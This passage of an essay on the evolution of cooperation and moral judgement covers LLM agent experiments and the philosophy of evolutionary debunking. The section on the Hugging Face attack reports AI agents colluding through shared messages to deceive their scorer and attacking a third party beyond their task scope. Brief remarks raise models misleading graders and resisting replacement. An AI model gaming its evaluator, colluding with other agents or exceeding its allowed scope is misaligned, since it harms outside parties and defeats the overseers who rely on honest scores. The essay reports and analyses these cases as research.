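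Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether agents could develop a reputation system themselves. Twelve agents, all running the same model, started with 10 units each and met in pairs for 12 rounds. In each pair, one agent could give up any share of its units, and the other received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so nobody could return a favour directly. Agents would end with an average of 30,720 units if everyone always gave everything, and with 10 each if nobody gave anything.

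Before giving, an agent learned what the recipient had given its last partner, what that partner had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. The half of the agents with the most resources survived to the next generation. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. This process continued for ten generations.

Cooperation rose sharply only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only in three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that agents end up refusing to give to one another when initial generosity is below some threshold, but five runs aren't enough to establish one. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents became only slightly more cooperative, and GPT-4o agents became less generous. All three models are now old, and GPT-4o's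 result doesn't necessarily reflect a lasting trait of OpenAI's models, since GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the models that Zúñiga Bolívar tested.

When agents could see only the recipient's last gift and nothing from before it, Claude's improvement was smaller and Gemini's disappeared. Without that earlier information, agents couldn't tell meanness from a justified refusal.

In another version, agents could also spend resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Gemini agents did this in 14.29% of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude agents did it in only 0.06%, but seemed to do somewhat better than they had without the option. The threat of punishment may have been enough to help them, but results varied so much between runs that the improvement could also be due to chance. Punishment evidently isn't beneficial in itself among language models or people.

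It is also unclear how much of the change was due to selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model tends to rewrite any strategy in a slightly kinder form, generosity will grow over generations even without selection. This growth would belong to the transmission term of the Price equation.

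To separate the effect of selection from the effect of the model rewording prompts, researchers need a comparison group in which survival is random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included one in an experiment on arithmetic. The agents all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. Even when the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67% over 25 rounds as the model reworded the prompts. The increase wasn't statistically significant with ten runs, but it was large enough to show why the comparison is needed.

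### Partner choice in the market for AI

The market is the most obvious counterpart of partner choice. Human Progress published an argument that selection now favours the opposite of selfishness, because consumers want safe and accurate AI systems and companies have a reason to provide them. This depends on whether customers can recognise such systems, and Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment shows what may happen when they can't.

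Each population had 20 agents, and each agent started with 1,000 units of currency. Agents earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong, to a hard multiplication problem. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money. In the other, nobody checked the answers, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they produced. An agent that used 310 tokens, about the average at the start, lost 210 units a round and went bankrupt after five rounds. New agents with reworded copies of the most profitable agents' prompts replaced the bankrupt ones.

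Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% where wrong answers were costly, but fell from 37% to 10% where only tokens were. In the second case, the market selected for brevity, and the prompts filled with instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". Accuracy fell because the model needs to write out its working to get such sums right. The agents didn't know how they earned money or even that they could go bankrupt, so their taking money for useless answers isn't evidence of selfishness.

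The task is artificial, and real customers would eventually notice that a calculator was wrong nine times out of ten. They are less likely to notice errors in legal advice or a summary of a long report. In such cases, customers will favour assistants that seem accurate and are cheap to run.

The market for AI assistants also differs from the partner choice that Baumard and colleagues describe, because only the customers choose. An assistant ordinarily can't leave a demanding user for a more considerate one. We should therefore expect good service where customers can judge it, as with cleaner fish, but no comparable pressure towards terms that are fair to both sides.

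Agents can choose each other in simulations. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9 to 14% of actions when agents had to compete to survive under moderate pressure. There were no attacks when all the agents survived but had to attract mates to reproduce. This resembles what biologists would predict, but the paper attributes the agents' behaviour to the language model's pretraining. The agents may have avoided violence because people write about courtship differently from war, in which case mate choice prompted the behaviour without selecting for it.

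### Large groups and binding agreements

Two players can make their cooperation depend on each other's conduct, but this is much harder in a large group. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users whose assistants played group games. Each user chose one of three models and asked it for either a selfish strategy or one that served the group. Users then compared results with another user picked at random, and were more likely to copy that user's choice if it had earned more. The simulation ran for 2,000 generations, with occasional random changes.

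In the public goods game, each player decides whether to contribute one unit to a fund, which doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all members. In a group of 4, a contributor gets back half a unit from her own contribution, so contributing leaves her 0.5 units worse off. In a group of 64, she gets back 1/32 of a unit, so contributing leaves her about 0.97 units worse off. In the collective risk game, at least half the group must contribute to avert a disaster. In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that grows back only if enough of them show restraint.

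The table gives the results at the end of the simulations. Welfare is 0% for the worst possible total and 100% for the best.

| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Zúñiga Bolívar regards the difference between such results and his own as an open question. Group size probably explains much of it. In a pair, a player can retaliate against the one who cheated. In a group of 64, withholding a contribution also hurts everyone who contributed, and the players couldn't have singled out the cheaters anyway, because they saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. Willis and colleagues had deliberately left out reputation and any choice of partners.

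The selfishness also came from the users. The models wrote the kind of strategy users asked for, and selfish requests spread because the users who made them earned more. So even if a developer made assistants that did exactly what their users wanted, all the users could end up worse off.

Binding agreements can change this. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four kinds of social dilemma, including the single game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 described above. The models consistently did not cooperate in the unmodified games. Tewolde and colleagues then added repetition, reputation, mediators or contracts.

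A mediator is a third party that chooses for any player who delegates the choice to it, following a rule that everyone knows in advance. For example, it might cooperate if both players use it and defect if only one does. A player whose partner uses this mediator gets 2 by using it too, and only 1 by defecting independently. If the partner defects independently, the player gets 1 either way, so using the mediator is never worse than defecting. A contract can also remove the incentive to defect, by moving money between the players. If a player who exploits a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2 units, the exploiter keeps only 1 of his 3, less than the 2 he would have earned by cooperating.

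Mediators and contracts produced the most cooperation. Repetition worked much less well when players' partners varied. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated societies in which the more successful models became more common, and this competition increased cooperation under these arrangements. This is good evidence that selection for individual success doesn't have to favour cheating.

However, the models justified most of their decisions at least partly by self-interest, so this result is not evidence of good character. Tewolde and colleagues describe their approach as "morality-agnostic", and its advantage is that it could work even for completely selfish agents. But it needs somebody to enforce the contracts, and Hendrycks worries about AI systems that have become too powerful for anyone to do that.

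### Cooperation in the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the most striking case so far of AI agents cooperating outside a designed game. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes it. OpenAI's agents were taking a computer-security test that included some tasks that were impossible by mistake. Many of the agents looked for a way to cheat, and in doing so discovered that they could leave messages for each other. They eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

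They divided the work among themselves, and developed conventions for claiming a task or telling others to stop. Their main aim was to find a general way of deceiving the program that would score them. The attack grew out of this effort, and METR thinks its main purpose was to find out how the scoring worked. (METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and some of the activity was missing from them.)

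Many of the agents were copies of the same few models, but kin selection doesn't explain why they helped each other, because nobody was breeding from the agents that helped most during those days. The agents had a common interest, because a method that fooled the scorer would have worked for all of them. In Tomasello's account, early humans had a similar reason to help their hunting partners. The agents could also draw on what people have written about organising joint projects, so they didn't need to evolve a division of labour.

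Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. This may have been partly altruistic, but some of these agents had already seen something that made them believe the scorer would reject their work, so they may have risked almost nothing by helping.

The agents' rules protected their joint project, but not Hugging Face or the people who had meant the agents to work alone. Humans can behave this way too, as when burglars share their loot fairly. In Tomasello's account, hunters had reason to care about their partners long before they had reason to care about strangers. Making agents better at cooperating with each other could therefore make them more dangerous, unless they also recognise obligations to people outside the group.

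### Cooperation without moral judgement

Waibel's robots shared food using neural networks with a few dozen connections, so sharing doesn't require the thought that not sharing would be wrong. Language models can express that thought, which makes their cooperation harder to interpret. For example, after ten generations of the donor game, one Gemini agent's strategy included "punishing inconsistent unfairness". Its instructions were to maximise its own resources, so by "unfairness" it may have meant only conduct that would reduce those resources.

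One test would be to have agents watch a game they will never join, then decide whether to pay to punish a cheat when nobody will know who paid, so that they gain no advantage from punishing. In 2004 Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher reported that more than half of their human observers would pay to punish someone who had kept most of a shared sum. If language models did the same, researchers would have to check whether the models were merely imitating people in such experiments, perhaps by using an unfamiliar game and form of cheating. Since a moral faculty includes being motivated by one's judgements, researchers would also have to test whether a model that condemns cheating avoids it when it would gain by cheating.

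The Hugging Face incident offers a little evidence about this. A comment on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* posted on the online forum LessWrong quotes the reasoning of an agent that decided not to take part because it considered the activity malicious. That refusal looks more like a moral judgement than anything the other agents did for each other. But METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks. Since that recognition didn't stop them, we can't be sure that a similar thought stopped the agent that refused.

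## Whether bodies, needs and feelings make the difference

Neither the agents that attacked Hugging Face nor the one that refused had a body to injure or a family to feed. Some philosophers would say that this alone rules out moral judgement. Their argument has three premises: human morality grew out of the needs of bodies that depend on care and can be hurt or die; AI systems have no such needs; and nothing without such needs can have a moral faculty, however well it imitates one. If all three are true, an assistant that refuses to write the pensioners' letter is doing something quite different from what the honest shopkeeper does, even if the two would agree about every case.

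The third premise doesn't follow from the first, because something can arise from a need and later continue without it. In Mesopotamia, writing began largely as a way of keeping accounts of grain and livestock, but people later used it to write poetry, which doesn't require having any accounts to keep. Anyone who makes this argument therefore has to show that bodily needs still contribute something to moral judgement that nothing else could.

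### From self-preservation to care

The philosopher Patricia Churchland, in *Neurophilosophy and Moral Values*, gives the first premise a biological basis. Animals that didn't look for food or avoid danger soon died, so the brain circuits for looking after oneself are very old. Warm-blooded animals could hunt at night, but gram for gram they needed ten times as much food as cold-blooded ones. Over millions of years, mammals came to have fewer young, with very immature brains that could adjust to their surroundings, but only if somebody looked after the young in the meantime. In Churchland's account, the mother's circuits for self-care expanded to include her babies, so a mother rat feels pain when a pup falls out of the nest and squeals. Small genetic changes later extended this care to mates in some species, and to kin and companions in the most social ones.

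Children then learn the norms of their group through approval, disapproval and stories, which change the brain's reward system. In *The Neurobiological Platform for Moral Values* (2015), Churchland lists four processes on which morality depends: caring, learning local practices, recognising what others feel and want, and solving social problems. Language models can already do something like the last three. For example, they have learned many local practices from text and can often infer what a character in a story feels. The argument from material therefore mainly concerns caring.

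The evidence that parental care mattered is stronger than the evidence about particular hormones. According to *Oxytocin and the Neurobiology of Prosocial Behavior*, the quality of parents' care correlates with changes in their measured oxytocin levels, and a nasal dose of oxytocin makes women more responsive to crying infants. But in a paper she co-wrote in 2013, Churchland herself asked whether such measurements could be trusted. In 2023, Kristen Berendzen and colleagues reported that prairie voles without working oxytocin receptors still formed lasting bonds with their mates. The wider claim that people's values rest on their capacity for attachment is a hypothesis, which Berendzen (2023) examines in *Understanding social attachment as a window into the neural basis*.

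Churchland's history also doesn't show that care could arise in only one way. Oxytocin occurs only in mammals, yet many birds, which have a closely related molecule, also look after helpless young. So oxytocin itself can't be essential to care. The comparison can't show whether a body is essential, because birds and mammals all have one.

### Evolved drives and programmed goals

Boudry defends the second premise, that AI systems have no needs. In his exchange with Müller and colleagues, he complains that people use the word "goal" for two different things. He says evolved creatures have drives that persist in every context and serve a self they try to preserve, while a programmed goal is narrow and depends on context. He adds that an assistant that nobody asks anything will stay idle forever.

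Boudry infers that language models show only the appearance of deception, just as a chatbot that declares its love shows only the appearance of love. He compares them with moths whose wing patterns mislead predators. The moth knows nothing about this, but the genes for the pattern become more common when it works, so something has a stake in the outcome. A released model's future doesn't depend on whether it misleads a particular user.

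Boudry's contrast between drives and goals is too sharp. People go on hunger strike, so human drives are less fixed than he suggests. Programmers also don't write goals into a language model the way they write rules. For example, nobody programmed the agents in the Hugging Face incident to deceive their scorer.

Boudry's account of deception also has trouble explaining some human cases. Suppose an eighty-year-old swindler has no children or other relatives. His lies to pensioners can't make his genes more common, but he is still deceiving them. Boudry could reply that the swindler's greed evolved because it helped his ancestors. In that case a history of selection is enough for deception, and a model can have one too, if training made certain answers more likely because they misled the graders. Boudry could instead reply that the swindler wants the money, but then the explanation no longer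 depends on genes, and the question is again whether an AI system can want anything.

Boudry concedes that the mere appearance of deception can be worrying. He also accepts that AI systems could evolve real drives in the wild, so he doesn't think the material they are made of prevents them from having such drives. His version of the second premise is about the systems people have built so far.

### Machines with something to lose

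Engineers might be able to build needs into machines instead of waiting for them to evolve. Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio propose this in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). Homeostasis is the regulation of an organism's internal state within the range it needs to stay alive, as when a person sweats or drinks. Man and Damasio regard feelings as the mental expression of how this regulation is going. They think a machine with something like homeostasis could have a source of motivation similar to feeling, and could then care about what it does.

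Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried out a small part of this idea in *Need is All You Need*. They trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits and let the digits affect its learning rate, or the size of its training steps. Digits from 5 to 9 raised the rate and digits from 0 to 4 lowered it. At regular intervals, the network could accept or reject the current digit's effect. It decided by simulating its own learning on recent images at the old and new rates and comparing the results.

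The researchers then repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits, so that a picture of a zero might count as a nine. When they did this 500 times in each pass through the data, the accuracy of a network with a fixed learning rate fell almost to chance, but the self-regulating network kept improving. With few or no swaps, the fixed rate worked slightly better.

Man and colleagues say that earlier "homeostatic" machines only kept some arbitrary number within limits, and that nothing happened to the machine itself if it failed. Similarly, among the simulated robots that evolved to share food, a hungry robot's network worked as well as a well-fed one's. The digit network does affect its own ability to learn, but calling it "vulnerable" overstates this. In the published pseudocode, the learning rate changes according to the digit the network predicts, whatever the actual digit is. A network that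 mistakes a 2 for a 7 gets the effect of a 7, so it can't harm itself by misclassifying a digit in the way Man and colleagues describe.

### A robot that can run out of power

A more demanding case would be a delivery robot that has to find its own charging points. If it just follows a rule to recharge at 20%, it needs power only as a car needs petrol. If instead low charge slows its processor, collisions blur its cameras, and it learns from experience what leads to either, its bad decisions impair the hardware it uses to make later ones. Without a backup, a bad enough mistake would also destroy everything it has learned.

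This robot has needs in every sense that doesn't require feeling, so it is a counterexample to the second premise. It doesn't affect the first premise, which concerns human history. The robot also shows that needs aren't enough for morality. Suppose its "discomfort" is the square of the percentage points missing from a full charge. If it has 80% and meets another robot with 20%, its own discomfort is 20², or 400, and the other's is 80², or 6,400. Transferring 20 points of charge would raise its own discomfort to 1,600 and lower the other's to 3,600. A robot designed to minimise its own discomfort won't make the transfer.

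Now suppose the robot also counts the other's discomfort, multiplied by a weight k. The transfer adds 1,200 to its total and subtracts 2,800k, so it will share if k is greater than about 0.43. On Churchland's account, mammals came to have something like a large k for their own offspring. Having needs doesn't by itself make k greater than zero.

Man and colleagues acknowledge that robots built for self-preservation could be dangerous. They mention a proposal to give such robots further feelings so that the robots can understand others' self-interest and have empathy. But understanding others' interests doesn't determine the value of k. A skilled swindler understands what pensioners fear, and a sadist can understand other people's pain and still have a negative k.

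A machine could also have a positive k and no needs of its own. It would transfer charge to any robot that was running low, and more readily than the first robot would, because it had nothing to lose. If there is a reason to deny that such a machine could be moral, it is presumably that the machine feels nothing.

### Neutral processes and neutral products

In *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, the philosopher Steve Torrance describes what he calls the Organic view. It holds that a moral agent has to reason with empathy, which requires sentience, the capacity to feel. Sentience requires a biological kind of self-organisation and self-maintenance. The delivery robot would probably not qualify, because it recharges itself but doesn't build and renew its own parts as a living cell does. Torrance says the view may be wrong but that people who design ethical machines should take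 it seriously.

He also asks whether we could owe AI systems anything. In *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics* (2014), he ties this mainly to whether a being can experience satisfaction or suffering. This is separate from whether it can make moral judgements, since we owe a great deal to newborn babies even though they can't make them.

A common reply to such views comes from Daniel Dennett, who argued in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that natural selection is an algorithm. Long division gives the same answer in pencil or in skywriting, because the answer depends on the steps, not the material. Selection likewise works in any material, including the computer memory in which Tierra's parasites evolved.

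But Dennett's point is about the process of selection, while the Organic view is about its products. Farmers have selected both wheat and cattle for thousands of years, but only the cattle produce milk. Some products of selection don't depend on the material, since both worms and computer programs can be parasites. Others do, and we can't tell whether a moral faculty does from the fact that selection can happen in a computer. So someone could accept Dennett's account of selection and still hold that only living things feel.

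Inferring that a neutral process has neutral products requires a further theory about minds. Dennett accepted a form of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role. On this view, pain is a state that injury typically causes and that makes a creature pull away, protect the injured part and avoid the same thing next time. Hilary Putnam pointed out in the 1960s that an octopus can presumably be in pain although its brain is very unlike ours. If guilt and sympathy are also defined by their roles, a machine with states in those roles would have them, whatever it was made of.

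John Searle rejected functionalism and denied that running the right program could be enough for a machine to think. But he wrote in 1980 that a man-made machine could think if it duplicated the relevant causes in the brain, perhaps even with a different chemistry. Practical Ethics' *Ethical Biological Naturalism and the Case Against Moral Status for AIs* (2023) applies a similar view to moral status, and concludes that a computer can't acquire it by behaving in the right way. So the dispute is about which features of a nervous system matter, and nobody has settled it.

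If functionalism is true, machines could have moral feelings, but it doesn't follow that any do. An assistant that writes "I'm so sorry to hear that" may have no state that plays the role of sympathy. It may have learned the sentence from people who felt sympathy. A functionalist would want to know whether something in the model responds to other people's misfortunes in general, lasts beyond the sentence, and affects what the model does when helping conflicts with its task.

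### Psychopathy and judgement without feeling

By definition, a moral faculty includes the capacity to feel moral emotions, so a system without feelings would lack part of one. It might still be able to judge acts wrong and act on those judgements. Psychopathy, a set of traits that includes shallow emotions, little guilt and little concern for victims, offers a limited test of this. If psychopaths can't judge that harming people is wrong, moral judgement probably depends on moral emotions. If they judge as other people do but aren't troubled by harming people, moral judgement can occur without those emotions.

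In 1995 James Blair reported that ten psychopaths in British secure hospitals did not distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention, but ten other patients did. Many philosophers took this as evidence that moral judgement needs emotion. Oddly, though, the psychopaths treated breaches of convention as seriously as moral wrongs, and Blair suspected that they did so to seem reformed.

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed that incentive in a 2012 study of 109 prisoners by telling them in advance that half of the listed acts were moral wrongs. Prisoners with high overall psychopathy scores sorted the acts about as well as the others, although some components of the score, including emotional deficits, predicted slightly worse results. A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld found only small associations between psychopathy and moral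 judgement.

Psychopaths may know right from wrong and not care, as people often conclude from these results, but the results don't establish it. Someone who knows what other people condemn can sort such a list correctly without condemning anything himself, and so could a language model. Blair's and Aharoni's studies also rely on the disputed distinction between moral and conventional wrongs.

Psychopaths aren't entirely without feeling either. In a brain-imaging study published in 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues showed psychopathic offenders films of hands being hurt or caressed. The offenders' brains responded less than other people's, but the difference shrank considerably when the researchers asked the offenders to empathise. Psychopaths also get hungry and feel pain, and they depended on somebody's care as infants. So a body and its needs don't guarantee concern for others, which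 agrees with the example of the robot. But because psychopaths do feel, their case isn't evidence of how a being that had never felt anything would judge.

### Evolving a moral agent on purpose

Some philosophers reject the third premise. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that a moral agent has to respond adequately to moral reasons and be responsible for its actions, but doesn't have to be conscious. Gudmunsen's reason is that people competently decide which beings are moral agents without knowing which non-humans are conscious, so consciousness can't be a condition. This doesn't follow, because goldsmiths competently identified gold for thousands of years without knowing that its atomic number is what makes it gold.

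Gudmunsen's more interesting argument is that designed systems usually aren't responsible for what they do, because their actions come from another agent's choices. For example, a machine might have a vast record of human moral decisions and always do what a human did in a matching situation. It would respond to moral reasons as well as people do, but only by deferring to human decisions. Evolution isn't an agent, so a system that evolved might be responsible in the way that people are.

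The proposal is therefore to evolve moral agents inside a simulated world. In Avida, an existing platform, small programs use up energy, reproduce with mutations and die. Researchers have found that programs that help their relatives can do better than those that help indiscriminately. Gudmunsen compares this behaviour with the simplest of three levels of response to moral reasons, that of bees, which defend the hive by instinct. At the second level are chimpanzees, which also have emotions and can represent what others want. Humans are at the third level because only they have moral concepts.

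To get beyond the first level, the simulated world would need enough variety to keep evolution going and a physics detailed enough for new organs to appear. The designer would also have to avoid intervening. If she generated 10,000 worlds and ran those most likely to produce brains, even that choice might make her the source of what the organisms later did, so Gudmunsen recommends choosing at random. Moral concepts have evolved only once on Earth, so one suggestion is to connect an evolved, chimpanzee-like program to a language model that could put the program's reasons into words.

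Gudmunsen admits that much of this is speculative. The least convincing step is the claim that nearly any complex world will favour cooperation, because cooperation spreads only under certain conditions. The claim that a bee stinging an intruder is responding to a moral reason is also a stretch, since honeybees defend their hive just as fiercely when it is full of honey stolen from another. The language model would also reintroduce human morality through its training text, although part of the purpose was to obtain a point of view that isn't ours.

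These organisms would have needs of a sort, because they would die when their energy ran out. But the energy is a number in a computer. A functionalist could accept that such an organism was hungry if the number played the right role. Searle would say that simulating hunger doesn't produce hunger, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. Evolving the organisms instead of designing them doesn't help decide between these answers.

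### Without the fear of death

The needs that made mammals care for their young also contribute to a good deal of greed, jealousy and fear, so lacking bodily needs may be an advantage as well as the defect described in the argument from material. In *Satori Before Singularity* (2012; "satori" is a Zen Buddhist word for awakening), Murray Shanahan suggests that an advanced AI system without our biological heritage might also lack our self-centred outlook. Human cognition evolved mainly to promote the survival of individuals and their offspring. He thinks this is why people find it so hard to stop seeing themselves as separate, lasting selves whose end would be a catastrophe.

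Shanahan adapts the philosopher John Campbell's thought experiment about intelligent creatures that keep splitting and merging. In Shanahan's version, they stay whole long enough to complete a train of thought. When one splits, each part keeps the original's memories, and when two merge, the result keeps as much as possible of both. Such creatures could investigate the world and tell themselves apart from others for practical purposes, but none would have much of a life story to protect. They might conclude only that there is thinking going on, rather than "I think, therefore I am," as Descartes did. Software could live like this more easily than animals, because memories are easier to copy, divide and join in a computer.

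He says he is exploring a possibility, not making a prediction. He also doesn't share the Organic view. He finds it natural to speak of a system's suffering, whatever the system is made of, if it is integrated enough to have purposes that could be thwarted.

A system without self-concern wouldn't necessarily be kind. In the two-robot example, Shanahan's suggestion removes the first robot's interest in its own battery but leaves k unchanged. If k is zero, the robot has no reason either to keep its charge or to give it away. Such a system would at least not harm people to save itself, but it might harm them in pursuit of another aim, since nothing in its makeup would count against doing so.

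Today's language models somewhat resemble Shanahan's creatures in one respect, since a company can run many copies of one assistant and end each conversation without any loss to the model. But, as Drexler noted, models may imitate people who value their lives, so an assistant may describe itself as an individual with one life to lose. Researchers can test whether it also acts like one, for example whether it resists replacement, without first deciding if it feels anything.

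## What different origins imply for moral knowledge

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin imagined people raised under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees. Worker bees drive out or kill the colony's males, many of them their own brothers, once the colony no longer needs them. Darwin thought that unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, that mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and that nobody would think of interfering. These people would still have a conscience, but they would feel guilty about different things.

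The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would surely aspire to a milder way of controlling the population. Darwin replied in his second edition that many human societies had controlled their populations by killing baby girls. Sidgwick was assuming that an intelligent bee could use reason to reject what she was raised to believe. If she couldn't, she would defend the killing of brothers as confidently as the shopkeeper condemns cheating. Each one's history would explain her confidence, so it would be hard to say why the shopkeeper should trust hers.

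*The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon, 2021) describes an imaginary alien species that raises the same problem. The aliens have universities, computers and ethics much like ours, but they also believe that nobody may enter certain forests, and the only reason they can give is that the forests are forbidden. Visiting scientists from Earth find large deposits of lead there and work out that the lead was once radioactive thorium. The radiation would have damaged the eggs and sperm of the aliens' ancestors, so natural selection favoured those who felt that they must stay away. Koon thinks that aliens who learned this could no longer reasonably trust their sense that the forests are forbidden. Most people would probably agree, but they then need to explain why human beliefs about cheating are more trustworthy.

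### Street's dilemma and Joyce's pill

Two philosophers published the best-known versions of this argument in 2006. Both aimed at moral realism, the view that some moral judgements are true and that their truth doesn't depend on what anyone thinks or feels. Sharon Street argued that realists face a dilemma:

1. Natural selection strongly influenced the content of people's evaluative judgements. For example, people tend to think they have reason to stay alive, help their families and return favours, and ancestors who thought so would have left more offspring.
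2. If realism is true, the truth about these matters is independent of the attitudes that selection gave us.
3. Either selection tended to lead people towards that independent truth, or it didn't.
4. If it didn't, our judgements could be right only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.
5. If it did, the reason must be that people who grasped moral truths had more offspring. This is a poor scientific explanation, because parents who felt that they must feed their children would have had more surviving children whether or not any independent moral truth required it.

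Realists therefore have to accept either scepticism or bad biology. Street's own response was to give up realism and keep moral knowledge.

Richard Joyce's argument builds on his hypothesis about the origin of moral judgement:

1. People evolved the capacity to make moral judgements because such judgements strengthened their motivation to cooperate.
2. This explanation neither states nor assumes that any moral judgement is true.
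3. We have no evidence for moral truths that doesn't depend on this capacity.
4. If a belief comes from a process that has nothing to do with its truth, and nothing else supports it, we aren't justified in holding it.

Joyce illustrates the last premise with a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo and forget having taken it. Someone who learns that she may have taken this pill should stop trusting her belief, even though it is true. She can recover it by checking a history book. Joyce concludes that moral beliefs are unjustified, but not that they are false, and he thinks we have no equivalent of a history book for checking them.

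Koon tries to show why a belief's origin should matter. Things selected or designed for one job are usually useless for most others. A heart, for example, pumps blood but can't do arithmetic. Suppose someone hands you a clicking box and tells you that it detects "morphic resonance fields". If you then learn that the manufacturer built it as a metronome, you should doubt that it detects such fields, even though you have no idea what they are. Similarly, if our moral sense evolved to make us cooperate, we have reason to doubt that it detects independent moral truths, even if we don't know any of those truths.

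We can sometimes answer such doubts. Reading is too recent for natural selection to have shaped it much, but we can check that we read correctly by writing a note and asking a friend to read it aloud. Koon argues that we have no comparable check for morality, because no experiment could show whether cruelty is good or bad.

### Whether realists can help themselves to a moral truth

David Enoch replies that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed people towards beliefs that promote survival, such as the belief that they should care for their children. If survival is good, then acting in ways that promote it is usually good too, so many of these beliefs will be true. Their truth is then no coincidence, even though selection didn't favour them for being true. Knut Skarsaune makes a similar argument from the premise that pleasure is good and pain is bad.

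Both arguments begin with a moral belief, but the debunker has called moral beliefs into question. Koon compares this to a man whose colleague has put a drug in his coffee that makes half of those who take it hallucinate geese. On the way home, the man sees three geese in a field and concludes that he can't be hallucinating because he can see them. He may be unaffected by the drug, but he can't find that out by looking at the geese.

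Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, defends realism but largely accepts this criticism. Someone still dizzy from being spun round needs a landmark to restore trust in her sense of direction, and can't rely on her feeling that west is on her left. Similarly, in his view, realists may rely on the claim that survival is good only after weakening the debunking argument in some other way, which he tries to do.

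One of his replies is that the argument would also undermine perception. We believe that accurate eyesight helped our ancestors avoid predators, but we know about predators only by perceiving them. If we may take some perceptions for granted in defending perception, he asks, why not take some moral beliefs for granted in defending morality? Koon answers that we can use a faculty without independent proof that it is reliable, as long as we have no good evidence that it is unreliable. Our best account of how vision evolved gives no such evidence, while our best account of the moral sense does. This seems right if the evolutionary account of morality is well supported.

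Shafer-Landau also objects that Joyce's pill is a bad model of evolution. The pill plants a complete belief, whereas selection gave people inclinations that they can examine and resist. Abolitionists in the American slave states overcame the powerful influence of their upbringing, and debunkers haven't shown that evolved biases are any harder to overcome. We also hold many moral beliefs that don't seem useful for reproduction, such as a concern for distant peoples and future generations, and we could use these to test the others. A debunker who replies that such beliefs grow out of sympathy, which did evolve because it was useful, would need to show this for each belief, and nobody has come close to doing so.

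Shafer-Landau's most ambitious suggestion is that people may know some moral truths through the same ability that gives them mathematical knowledge. The fact that there are infinitely many prime numbers doesn't cause anything, but people know it by thinking about it. If the same ability lets people know some moral truths, its success in mathematics would be independent evidence that it is reliable, like the landmark that the dizzy person needed. Shafer-Landau admits that nobody has shown it to be the same ability. The moral claims that most resemble mathematics also have very little content. For example, a bee and a human could both accept that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third, but this doesn't tell them whether killing one's brother is better or worse than sparing him.

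### Doubts about the evolutionary premise

The debunking arguments also depend on biology that may be wrong. One doubt about Joyce's hypothesis is the lack of good evidence for a distinct moral faculty. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* argues separately against Street. Attitudes to slavery and to the rights of women and gay people have changed within centuries or even decades, much too fast for genetic evolution. Nearly all societies forbid incest, but they disagree about which relatives the rule covers. Some rules against harm exist everywhere, but their exceptions vary so much that the rules have little content in common. Street's examples may also be unrepresentative. Few people think it is permissible to kill their stepchildren, although doing so could have benefited their own offspring. Many people condemn racism, and that condemnation is harder to explain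 by reproductive advantage.

Street can reply that selection shaped only basic tendencies, which culture then built on. But the models she relies on, kin selection and reciprocal altruism, explain helpful behaviour, not the belief that one has a duty to help.

If human morality comes mostly from culture, the debunker has to show that moral truth has no influence on cultural change, which isn't obvious. People who learn from each other can notice inconsistencies and weigh evidence, and this has worked well in science. However, an experiment can still refute a scientific theory that spread because its author was powerful, while there is no such test for a moral custom that spread because it made a town rich, as honest dealing with foreign merchants may have done. The cultural account therefore makes the debunking argument less certain but doesn't defeat it.

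Poor evidence about our evolutionary past may not help the realist much. Isserow (2019), in *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, finds weak support for both Street's and Joyce's evolutionary accounts. For instance, guilt and similar emotions could have kept our ancestors cooperating without any moral concepts, and language, which Joyce thinks moral judgement requires, itself depends on a good deal of earlier cooperation. But Isserow argues that moral knowledge could be threatened even if we just can't tell whether our moral beliefs have a debunking history or a harmless one. Similarly, the man with the spiked coffee didn't know that he was hallucinating, but a serious chance of it was enough to undermine his knowledge. How serious the chance is in the moral case depends partly on whether moral judgement is a by-product of general intelligence, since Koon allows that the debunking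 argument might fail if our moral beliefs came from an all-purpose way of processing information.

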